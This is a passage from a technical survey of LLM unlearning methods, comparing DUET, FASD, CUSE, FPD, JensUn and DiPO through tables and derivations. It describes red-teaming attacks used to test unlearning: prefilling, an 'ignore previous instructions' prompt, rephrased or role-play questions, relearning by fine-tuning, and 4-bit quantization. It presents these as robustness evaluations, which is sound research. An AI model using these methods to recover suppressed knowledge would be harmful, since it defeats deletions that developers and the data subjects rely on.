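| Model | Harry Potter questions | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| FLAT | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
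| Training on refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

DUET comes close to its teacher on all three measures. On WMDP, it reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% on biosecurity and from 43.7% to 26.6% on cybersecurity. Both results are slightly better than RMU's, and the MMLU score didn't fall. But the teacher's instruction for cybersecurity was to refuse all questions about computer security, including harmless ones, and losing those answers would barely change MMLU's average over 57 subjects.

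The results on Harry Potter were weaker for other models. The score fell from 31.9 to 16.7 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 50.4 to 24.6 for Mistral-7B, so about half of the overlap with the correct answers remained. The learning rate also matters a lot. For Llama, training at a third of the chosen rate left the Harry Potter score at 24.8, and training at slightly more than twice the chosen rate cut the score on general questions to 52.8.

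The number of matched tokens, $K$, affected retention more than forgetting. Raising $K$ from 1 to 1000 changed the Harry Potter score only from 5.7 to 6.1, but it raised the score on general questions from 63.2 to 76.3. A single refusal word is enough to start a refusal, and the other 999 logits seem to help mainly by keeping the rest of the student's predictions from changing. With $K = 5000$, both forgetting and retention were slightly worse than with $K = 1000$.

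The student can only be as good as its teacher. A plain instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter did somewhat worse (10.1) than the one Claude Sonnet 4 refined over several rounds. An instruction to refuse every question did badly on both measures, leaving the Harry Potter score at 25.6 and cutting the general score to 50.5. Averaging the logits of three teachers with differently worded refusal instructions also weakened forgetting, probably because each wording favours different opening words.

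The evidence for the single loss is inconsistent. In one table, replacing DUET's retention part with an ordinary KL term leaves forgetting intact (6.2) but harms general knowledge. In another, apparently the same change almost prevents forgetting (30.3). Zhong and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report two different scores for the main DUET model on the 500 questions, 6.0 and 4.9.

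### Tokens the student still favours

A loss on the teacher's top tokens can reach zero while the student still gives the secret a high probability. Suppose the vocabulary has two refusal words, a secret and one other word, and $K = 2$. The teacher's top two tokens are the refusal words, so the loss raises their logits to the teacher's level but never touches the secret's. The table shows where training leads if the logits are free parameters:

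| | First refusal word | Second refusal word | Secret | Other | Probability of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Student before training | 5 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 99.9% |
| After one-sided matching | 10 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 84% |
| After two-sided matching | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 9% |

*Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, April 2026), which shares two authors with DUET, adds a second sum to the loss. This sum runs over the student's own top $K$ tokens and pulls their logits toward the teacher's too, so the loss now pushes down the logits of a secret that the student still favours.

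In the example, with equal weights and small steps, the secret's logit stops falling at 8 instead of reaching the teacher's 4, because the second refusal word overtakes it there. The secret is then outside the student's top two, so neither sum includes it. With $K = 1000$, a token drops out of the sums only after falling below a thousand others, when its probability is normally negligible. A large $K$ also makes the original leak less likely, because the teacher's top thousand tokens may well include the secret.

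The experiments fit this, since the second sum helped only a little. Zhong and colleagues wanted a model that forgets Harry Potter, still answers questions on neighbouring topics such as *Fantastic Beasts*, and resists prefilling, an attack that begins the model's answer with words of agreement. Prefilling is a natural weak point for DUET because it skips the one position that DUET trains. They put all the training data into question-and-answer form, added prefilled prompts, and gave the teacher a separate instruction for each goal. These are their results, in percent or ROUGE:

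| Training | Harry Potter | General questions | Neighbouring topics | Successful prefilling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 |
| Labels (refusals and correct answers) | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| DUET with one combined instruction | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 |
| Separate instructions, one-sided loss | 3.2 | 74.0 | 57.6 | 12.5 |
| Separate instructions, two-sided loss | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 |
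| Separate instructions, KL on rescaled logits | 3.9 | 82.3 | 56.3 | 23.5 |

Most of the improvement over DUET came from giving the teacher a separate instruction for each goal. Adding the second sum then raised retention by a few points but didn't change the success rate of prefilling. The last row, the closest thing to a test of raw logits, uses the BiLD loss, which turns differences between the top logits into probabilities and applies KL in both directions. The model trained with BiLD resisted prefilling less well but kept more general knowledge, so raw logits weren't better on every measure.

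In the DUET paper, training on refusals barely reduced the score on the 100 standard Harry Potter questions (from 32.1 to 31.0), while here training on labels reduced it to 0.3. The training data differed, but the result here shows that labels can make this model refuse. The soft reference's real advantage over labels is that it does less damage to everything else.

### Fixed answers or the student's own

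Any method that trains beyond the first token has to choose the partial answers on which to compare teacher and student. It can use a fixed text, such as the answer in the forget set, but the student's output drifts away from that text as unlearning succeeds, so training can miss the student's new mistakes. It can instead have the student generate an answer and run the teacher on the same words, as LEAF-OPD does.

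Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, compared the two on models that take images as well as text. The benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, contains fictitious people, each with a portrait and a biography. The teacher is the frozen original model, instructed not to disclose, confirm or reconstruct the information to be forgotten. For people the student should remember, the teacher is instead instructed to answer accurately and completely. The student writes its own responses, and the loss is forward KL at every token.

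CUSE also gives more weight to the words that depend on the person's identity. It replaces the face in the picture, or the name in the question, and measures how much less likely the original model then finds each word of the response:

$$\Delta_t = \log p^{\text{orig}}(y_t \,|\, x, y_{<t}) - \log p^{\text{orig}}(y_t \,|\, x^{\text{cf}}, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the real input and $x^{\text{cf}}$ is the altered one. Swapping $x$ for $x^{\text{cf}}$ makes a name much less likely but hardly changes the probability of a jacket's description. Tokens whose probability drops the most get up to three times the basic weight, and the weights are then rescaled to keep their average at one.

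With LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5% of the people to forget, the results were:

| Training | Multiple choice, forget set (%) | ROUGE-L, forget set | Multiple choice, retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.2 | 0.645 | 60.7 |
| Fixed responses | 57.0 | 0.372 | 60.3 |
| Student's responses, equal weights | 24.0 | 0.192 | 59.7 |
| Student's responses, random weights | 28.0 | 0.227 | 58.7 |
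| Student's responses, identity weights (CUSE) | 11.2 | 0.129 | 60.5 |

The source of the text made the largest difference. With fixed responses, the model learned to give less information in free answers but could still pick the right option almost as often as before. Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL works about equally well on either kind of text, but their teacher and student were both given the same problems to solve. An unlearning teacher tends to refuse where the fixed text may already be giving the answer, so the two disagree much more.

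The further drop from 24.0% to 11.2% is harder to interpret. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model at 11.2% is either refusing to choose or avoiding the right option, and neither would show that it knows less than a model at 24%. The lower ROUGE-L score is better evidence that the weights help.

### Does the teacher's distribution leak?

A prompted teacher still has the knowledge it is told to withhold, so it may still give the secret a higher probability than other possible answers, and a student that copies its distribution well would copy that preference. DUET's results don't settle whether this happens. Telling the student to ignore previous instructions raised its score only from 6.0 to 7.3, but the student has no hidden instruction to ignore. When Zhong and colleagues rephrased questions as research or fan fiction and asked each one ten times, the attack succeeded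 35.6% of the time, the lowest rate among the four methods they tested.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) test the objection more directly in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 120 multiple-choice questions about people in the forget set and instructed it to reply only "I don't know", which it did every time. They then compared the probabilities it assigned to the four option letters. The correct letter ranked highest for 43.3% of the questions, which is well above chance but below the original model's 64.2%. The instruction kept the answers out of the model's replies, but its output distribution still clearly contained information about them.

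Chen and colleagues give their own teacher a longer instruction, which says that the model has no information about the person. Another problem is that the teacher tends to complete a name when the student's answer already contains part of it. They therefore set the probabilities of the secret's tokens to zero in the teacher's distribution and rescale the rest, as SHRED and PROD do with the true token. They always block the first token of every known form of the secret, but they block a later token only right after the part of the name that precedes it. For "Jasper Norwood", they block the surname only after "Jasper", so it stays available elsewhere.

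Their method, FASD, trains the student toward this reference with forward KL on its own answers. A second loss applies NPO to just the secret words in the forget set's answers, and a third protects the retain set. Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Forced-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Original told to say "I don't know" | 0.0 | 43.3 |
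| FASD without NPO on the secret | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| FASD without the prompted teacher | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| FASD without blocking | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Full FASD | 5.0 | 15.8 |

The third row supports the objection. Even with the secret blocked, the student distilled from the prompted teacher still answered correctly half the time when it had to choose, although its free answers were mostly good refusals. Chen and colleagues conclude that refusal can hide knowledge and that suppressing the knowledge requires a separate loss. But suppression without the prompted teacher worked even less well than distillation alone, and they don't explain why combining the two works so much better.

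The benefit of blocking is also less certain than it looks. It reduced forced-choice accuracy from 21.7% to 15.8%, further from the paper's stated ideal of 25%. As with a membership attack, someone could exploit a result below chance by reversing it, but the right answer was spread fairly evenly over the four ranks. Accuracy was 27.7% when each option was also moved through all four positions. Full FASD thus leaves little usable preference on these questions, but unlike DUET, it requires a list of the secrets and their variants.

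In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure how much private data leaks through the reference itself. They take a model that never learned the data and train it on the targets that an unlearning method would use for the forget set. If the model can then answer questions about the forget set, it must have learned the answers from those targets.

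With Gemma4-E4B, the targets from UNDIAL and from attention smoothing contained substantial private information. Refusal labels contained little, but they were much further from the original model's distribution, a distance Gu and colleagues measure as $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}})$. They then varied the strength of UNDIAL and attention smoothing. Within each method, targets with less private information led to better forgetting, and targets further from the original led to a less useful model. Stronger edits usually change both properties of the targets at once, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

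The paper's own method, FPD, is meant to remove the information inside the teacher before it reaches the output. It zeroes the largest activations that names and image tokens produce in the feed-forward layers, where the teacher probably stores facts. For text, it then restores the original logits at the positions of names in the answer, to stay closer to the original distribution. This could bring back some of the removed information, because the logits at a first name predict the surname. On Qwen3.5-9B, FPD had the best balance between forgetting and remembering at every forget-set size, and on Gemma4-E4B it was competitive.

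None of the five methods that Gu and colleagues compare with FPD uses a prompted teacher. Their test would suit DUET well, because using the teacher's top 1,000 logits to train a model that has never encountered the secret would show how much those logits reveal about it.

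## JensUn: Jensen–Shannon divergence to a refusal

Most of the methods so far differ mainly in how they build the reference. JensUn uses about the simplest reference possible, a fixed refusal, and changes the divergence instead. Singh, Müller and colleagues introduced it in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025, revised 2026). They also trained a model toward the same refusal with KL, so the paper compares the two divergences with the target held fixed.

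### The two losses

For each question in the forget set, the target $y^*$ is the phrase "No idea", repeated and then cut to the same number of tokens as the original answer. The reference at each position is the one-hot distribution $\delta_{y^*_t}$ on the target's next token:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{x}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x, y^*_{<t}),\ \delta_{y^*_t}\big)$$

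On the retain set, the reference is the original model's full distribution after each part of the answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t}),\ p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

The KL version replaces the JSD with the KL divergence in both losses. Forward KL to a one-hot distribution is the same as ordinary training on the refusal, so the experiment also compares JensUn with the usual way of teaching a model to refuse.

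### The gradient at the start of training

Singh and colleagues explain JensUn's advantage with a lemma about the size of the forget gradient, meaning the sum of its absolute values over all the logits. Let $a$ be the model's probability for the refusal token. The size is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-a), \qquad \text{JSD: } a(1-a)\log\frac{1+a}{a}$$

The KL result follows from the gradient $p_j - q_j$, which is $a - 1$ for the refusal token and $p_j$ for every other token. The other tokens' probabilities sum to $1-a$, so the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to $2(1-a)$.

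For the JSD, the midpoint $m$ gives the refusal token a probability of $(1+a)/2$ and every other token $p_j/2$. The log ratio $\log(p_j/m_j)$ is therefore $\log\frac{2a}{1+a}$ for the refusal token and $\log 2$ for the rest. Averaging over the model's distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \log 2 - a\log\frac{1+a}{a}$$

Substituting both into the general JSD gradient from "How the divergences behave" gives

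$$-\tfrac12\, a(1-a)\log\frac{1+a}{a} \ \text{ for the refusal token}, \qquad +\tfrac12\, a\,p_j\log\frac{1+a}{a} \ \text{ for the others}$$

The gradients on the other tokens add up to the same size as the gradient on the refusal token, and the two halves together give the lemma.

| Probability of the refusal token, $a$ | KL gradient | JSD gradient | KL ÷ JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.000 | 0.00001 | about 145,000 |
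| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 1.800 | 0.216 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 3.0 |

At the first step, the retain gradient is zero under either divergence. The original model rarely starts an answer with "No", so the KL forget gradient starts close to its maximum of 2, with no retain gradient to counter it. Singh and colleagues argue that this moves the model so far from the original that later training can't repair the damage. The JSD forget gradient starts near zero, so the two losses stay roughly balanced. The researchers recorded both gradients during training and found this pattern. With KL, the quality of the model's general answers dropped early and never recovered, while with the JSD it barely changed.

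The size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients and so cancels most of the 289-fold difference in the first few steps, when only the forget loss has a gradient. Once the retain loss has a gradient too, the JSD changes the balance between the losses. When the distributions being compared nearly match, the retain gradient under the JSD is a quarter of its size under KL. At $a = 0.001$, switching from KL to the JSD therefore shrinks the forget gradient 289-fold but the retain gradient only about fourfold, which raises the retain loss's relative weight about 70-fold. At $a = 0.5$, the two reductions nearly cancel, so the JSD protects the model mainly before it has learned to refuse.

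JensUn also lowers accuracy on the retain set early in training. In the training curves, this accuracy falls over the first 50 steps and returns to its original level at around step 175. The forgotten answers are gone by step 100, but stopping then would leave retain-set accuracy below its original level.

### Less prominent facts and worst-case scoring

Singh and colleagues built a dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), to test unlearning on real facts that a model learned in ordinary training. (An earlier version of *Unlearning That Lasts* called it LKF, for lesser-known facts.) LPF has 100 forget questions about five historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. Its 500 retain questions cover related topics, such as other space missions and other eruptions, and 100 of them are for testing only. The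 answers are specific names, dates and places, which a model is unlikely to guess. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that has forgotten everything would still guess about half of those correctly.

The scoring is stricter than in most earlier work. Three small language models write 15 paraphrases of each forget question. The model being tested answers each paraphrase on its own and again after three answered retain questions, which encourage it to answer instead of refusing. A fact counts as forgotten only if every response is wrong. Compared with asking each question once, this worst-case scoring raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points for the original Llama 3.2 3B and by 43 points for RMU. Most of what RMU seemed to have removed was therefore still available to someone who rephrased the question.

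A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each response contains the answer. ROUGE is unreliable for short factual answers. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 and the correct "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.50. Six people checked 360 of the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them.

A judge model measures general usefulness by comparing the unlearned model's answers to 300 everyday instructions with the original model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the unlearned model wins, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the two models are equally good.

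### JSD against KL

These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on LPF:

| Model | Worst-case forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| KL to the refusal | 1 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 0.48 |

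KL and JensUn forget equally well, since their scores differ by one question. JensUn keeps more of the retain set than KL, and its general answers are almost as good as the original model's. MMLU doesn't show this advantage because a model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice exam and still write badly.

In one published example, the KL model is asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining* and begins "No, not that The Shining, the other one." Training with KL has apparently made the model start with "No" even on subjects far from the forget set.

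With 300 instructions, the sampling error of each win rate is at most about 0.03, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.48 is unlikely to be chance for these two models. But each row comes from one training run, and the comparison is less controlled than it looks:

- JensUn used a learning rate of 1e-5 and twice as much weight on the forget loss as on the retain loss. KL used 3e-6 and equal weights. Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately, which is fair, but they report only two learning rates for KL and no search over its loss weights.
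- The KL version changes both losses at once. Nobody trained a model with the JSD on the forget set and KL on the retain set, or the reverse, so the experiment can't show which of the two replacements helped.
- KL appears only in the experiments with this model on LPF.

In a longer run without paraphrases, KL at the lower of its two learning rates left 66% of the answers in place but still cut the win rate to 0.42. It had therefore damaged the model's general answers before removing much knowledge, which a badly chosen learning rate alone doesn't easily explain.

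### Other models and more people to forget

JensUn's results also hold for other models. On LPF, its worst-case forget accuracy was 3% with Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 1% with Llama 3.1 8B, and both models kept win rates just above 0.5.

RWKU was harder because the model has to generalise from a forget set of paragraphs about famous people to a test that uses questions. Singh and colleagues had Phi-3 Mini forget ten people at once. JensUn reduced worst-case accuracy from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank probes and from 78.6% to 6.1% on questions. Gradient difference left 22.3% and 22.1%, and NPO left more than half on both. JensUn's win rate on everyday instructions was 0.52, but that doesn't measure the loss of neighbouring knowledge, where accuracy dropped from about 60% to just over 40%.

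Increasing the number of people to forget from ten to twenty without retuning raised forget accuracy to 20.4% on the fill-in-the-blank probes and 16.9% on questions, the latter nearly three times its earlier value. General answers were as good as before, so the extra people mainly made forgetting less complete. Retuning might fix this, but a company that receives deletion requests continually would need to retune each time.

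### Relearning

To see whether further training would break the habit of refusing, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 200 general-knowledge questions (benign relearning) or on LPF's retain set, neither of which contains the forgotten answers. The table gives worst-case forget accuracy in percent:

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before relearning | After general questions | After the retain set |
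|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL to the refusal | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL to the refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The KL model recovered more than half of what the original model knew, so its near-perfect forgetting score mostly reflected refusals rather than lost knowledge. JensUn trained toward the same words and resisted recovery far better. After 200 steps, it was no more resistant than RMU to fine-tuning on the retain set, and its advantage there depends on the second 200 steps. The drop from 23% to 3% is large but comes from a single pair of runs, so someone should repeat them.

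The paper doesn't establish why the choice of divergence matters so much. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Relearning used 600 steps at 1e-5, which matches JensUn's unlearning rate but is more than three times KL's. With AdamW, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights can move, so the KL model may have stayed closer to the original, making the forgotten knowledge easier to restore. But doubling KL's training steps didn't make it more robust, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the JSD allows a higher learning rate without ruining the model, that would itself be a practical advantage.

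Singh and colleagues also tested whether an attacker with part of the forget set could recover the rest. After 1,000 steps of training on two of the five topics, the JensUn model answered 9 of the 60 questions on the other three. When they retrained it on half of the Salem questions, it answered one of the other ten. Rounding the weights to 4-bit precision, which can restore knowledge after some unlearning methods, recovered nothing. They didn't run these attacks on the KL model. They also didn't look for the answers in the JensUn model's internal activations or rank them against other options, as Chen and colleagues did for a prompted refusal. Resistance to relearning is also separate from matching the right outputs (see "Matching a model that never saw the data").

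### The follow-up from the same group

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between JSD and KL. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the same Tübingen laboratory, comes closest. It tested JensUn on a new benchmark, SUITE, but without a KL baseline. SUITE covers two of LPF's topics, along with Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. It adds reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and indirect questions that identify the event without naming it.

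After JensUn training on only direct questions about the Challenger disaster, the model scored 0% on direct questions but 12% once the test included reverse questions. Adding reverse questions to the training data brought the score back to 0%. LPF's paraphrases had therefore missed a type of question that could still elicit the answers.

The next experiment removed the four topics from Llama 3.2 3B one after another:

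| Model | Worst-case forget accuracy (%) | Gibberish on forget questions (%) | Answer quality (50 = original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 37.5 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 38.1 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 48.5 |

JensUn still forgot more than the older methods, but it no longer had an advantage in general answer quality. The quality score is a win rate with a different judge and stricter tie rules than the 0.48 on LPF, so the two aren't directly comparable. But gradient difference scored higher than JensUn here, after scoring much lower on LPF. Questions in other languages and role-playing prompts raised JensUn's forget accuracy only slightly, to 16%. All of these tests use isolated questions, as the LPF tests do, so they don't show what someone could extract over a conversation.

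The gibberish probably occurs because JensUn cuts "No idea" to the length of the original answer. If that answer is one token long, the model learns only to output "No", and nothing in the loss determines what follows. When Peleg and colleagues asked about Britney Spears's public crisis in 2007, the JensUn model began "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani". DUET also trains only the first token, but its teacher's most likely opening words lead naturally into a refusal.

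Singh and colleagues checked whether refusals spread to the retain set and found few. Of 4,000 responses, 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of refusals, and the share was highest (9%) on topics close to the Cod Wars. This check wouldn't count an answer that starts with a stray "No" and then continues.

JensUn++, the new method in the follow-up, keeps the JSD but trains toward a complete refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." It also rescales the forget loss during training by

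$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of one loss on the logits and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Peleg and colleagues introduced this because they found that the forget gradient dominates early in training and the retain gradient dominates later, which undercuts the claim that the JSD balances the losses by itself.

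Without the rescaling, JensUn++ didn't forget at its normal learning rate and needed one 13 times higher, so the forget loss must have been too weak relative to the retain loss for much of training. The lemma describes one way this could happen. If the first word of the refusal has a probability of one in a million, the JSD gives it almost no gradient, and the retain loss can hold the model in place. LPF's results may show the same problem, because raising JensUn's retain weight from 2 to 3 increased forget accuracy from 2% to 38%. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a refusal to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, or by starting with KL at a low weight and switching to the JSD later, although nobody has tested that combination here.

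JensUn++ also changes which positions the loss covers. JensUn computes its forget loss only after the question and the earlier words of the refusal. JensUn++ sometimes inserts the first few tokens of the original answer and trains the model to refuse from there. When Peleg and colleagues left out these partial answers, worst-case forget accuracy on the Challenger questions rose from 0% to 48%, even though the training loss had fallen below one millionth, meaning the model matched its target almost perfectly on the training sequences.

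## DiPO: toward one distribution, away from another

JensUn trains the model toward a single reference distribution on the forget set. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two distributions, one the model should prefer and one it should move away from. The paper's method, DiPO, was designed to address a weakness in NPO.

### A preference with one side missing

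Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_w$, the winner) and one dispreferred ($y_l$, the loser). The standard loss for such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The forget set supplies the losing answer but no winner, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, deleted the winner's term:

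$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)$$

This is another form of the NPO loss from "Why token labels are a coarse target". Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

They also tracked $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}})$ on the forget set during training on TOFU. It exploded under gradient ascent. Under NPO it levelled off at a moderate value, and the model still wrote fluent sentences with wrong facts. They concluded that a moderate, stable divergence is better than a maximal one, although some earlier methods had deliberately maximised it. The methods they compared also differ in other ways, but the conclusion makes sense because a retrained model still writes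 ordinary English about an author it has never heard of, so its distribution can't be extremely far from the original model's.

Another of their results suggests that NPO needs a positive signal. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the sentence templates while NPO removes the facts. If so, the retain set partly substituted for the preferred response that NPO leaves out.

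*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) restores the preferred answer. Its method, AltPO, pairs each answer to be forgotten with an alternative on the same subject, written by a language model. Qin and colleagues object that good alternatives require carefully designed prompts or domain knowledge, because the space of possible answers is so large. Since the vocabulary is finite, they instead define the preference between two next-token distributions.

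### From a token's reward to a loss

The derivation starts from an earlier method, token-level DPO, which treats every next token as a separate decision. The model earns a reward for its choices and pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from the original model. If $Q_i$ is the value of choosing token $i$, the best possible model is

$$p^*_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,p^{\text{orig}}_i\, e^{Q_i/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_i = \beta\log\frac{p^*_i}{p^{\text{orig}}_i} + \beta\log Z$$

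The token's reward $r_i$ is its value minus the average value of the original model's choices. The subtraction removes $\log Z$:

$$r_i = \beta\log\frac{p^*_i}{p^{\text{orig}}_i} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p^*)$$

DiPO's new step is to give a reward to a whole distribution $q$, by averaging $r_i$ over it:

$$r(q) = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p^*)\right]$$

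Let $q^w$ be the preferred distribution and $q^l$ the dispreferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses, sets the probability of preferring $q^w$ to $\sigma(r(q^w) - r(q^l))$. The last KL term doesn't depend on $q$, so it cancels in the difference. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training gives

$$L_{\text{DiPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(q^l\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^w\,\|\,p) + C\right]\big)$$

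$$C = \mathrm{KL}(q^w\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q^l\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}})$$

with each KL summed over the positions in the answer. At the start $p = p^{\text{orig}}$, so the bracket is zero. The loss then falls as the gap between the two divergences widens.

Qin and colleagues conclude from the gradient that training moves the model closer to $q^w$ and further from $q^l$. This isn't always true, because they treat the two divergences as if they could change independently. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ on a logit is $p_j - q_j$, and when one such term is subtracted from the other, $p_j$ drops out:

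$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DiPO}}}{\partial z_j} = \beta\, w\,(q^l_j - q^w_j), \qquad w = 1 - \sigma(\beta[\dots])$$

Training only to match the preferred distribution $q^w$ stops changing the model once $p = q^w$. DiPO instead uses $q^w$ to set a direction. With a fixed pair, it keeps pushing the logits that way even if $p$ reaches $q^w$, and the push only weakens as $w$ shrinks.

### One position with four tokens

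DiPO makes both distributions from the model's own logits. It selects the most confident tokens, at least the top 5% of the vocabulary, and copies their logits into a "memory vector" $m$ that is zero everywhere else. Then

$$q^w = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha m), \qquad q^l = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

On the retain set the two swap roles, so the model learns to prefer the amplified version.

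Take the usual four tokens with probabilities (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and the secret first. Logits of (2.77, 0.69, 0, 0) produce them. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the top two tokens selected, the pair is

- preferred: logits (1.39, 0.35, 0, 0), probabilities (0.54, 0.19, 0.13, 0.13)
- dispreferred: logits (4.16, 1.04, 0, 0), probabilities (0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01)

If the logits are free parameters and the pair stays fixed, every step moves them in the direction $q^w - q^l$, which is (−0.39, +0.15, +0.12, +0.12). The table shows the result after moving 2 and 10 times that amount:

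| Total movement | Model's probabilities | KL from preferred | KL from dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.21, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 10 | (0.02, 0.56, 0.21, 0.21) | 1.45 | 3.37 |

The model nearly reaches the preferred distribution and then goes past it. By the last row it is much further from the preferred distribution than when it started, but the loss has kept falling because the other divergence grew faster.

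How soon the push weakens depends on $\beta$ and the length of the answer. Qin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ on TOFU. At that value, if the answer were only this one token, $w$ would drop only from 0.50 to 0.47 by the last row. With twenty such positions, it would drop to 0.12.

Their pseudocode rebuilds the pair from the current model at every step, which changes the picture again. When $\alpha$ is small and the selected tokens hold nearly all the probability,

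$$q^l_j - q^w_j \approx 2\alpha\, p_j\left[\log p_j + H(p)\right]$$

which is the gradient of the entropy loss from "Uniform and held-out references", multiplied by $2\alpha$. DiPO then flattens the model's predictions on the forget set and sharpens them on the retain set.

The construction doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so it needs no list of secrets. Unlike methods that lower one logit, it also lowers the logits of any synonyms among the selected tokens, but a synonym can still gain probability, as the second token does here. For Llama 2, the selected 5% is 1,600 tokens, which usually include nearly every sensible next word, though Qin and colleagues regard suppressing so few tokens as safe because the rest of the vocabulary is vast. The construction also relies on the selected logits being positive, since subtracting a multiple of a negative logit raises it. Adding a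 constant to every logit changes the pair of distributions, even though it leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

### Results on TOFU

Qin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for ten epochs and averaged over five seeds. These are the scores on the 10% split, at the epoch with the best forget quality and at the last epoch:

| Method | Best epoch: forget quality | Utility | Last epoch: forget quality | Utility |
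|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |
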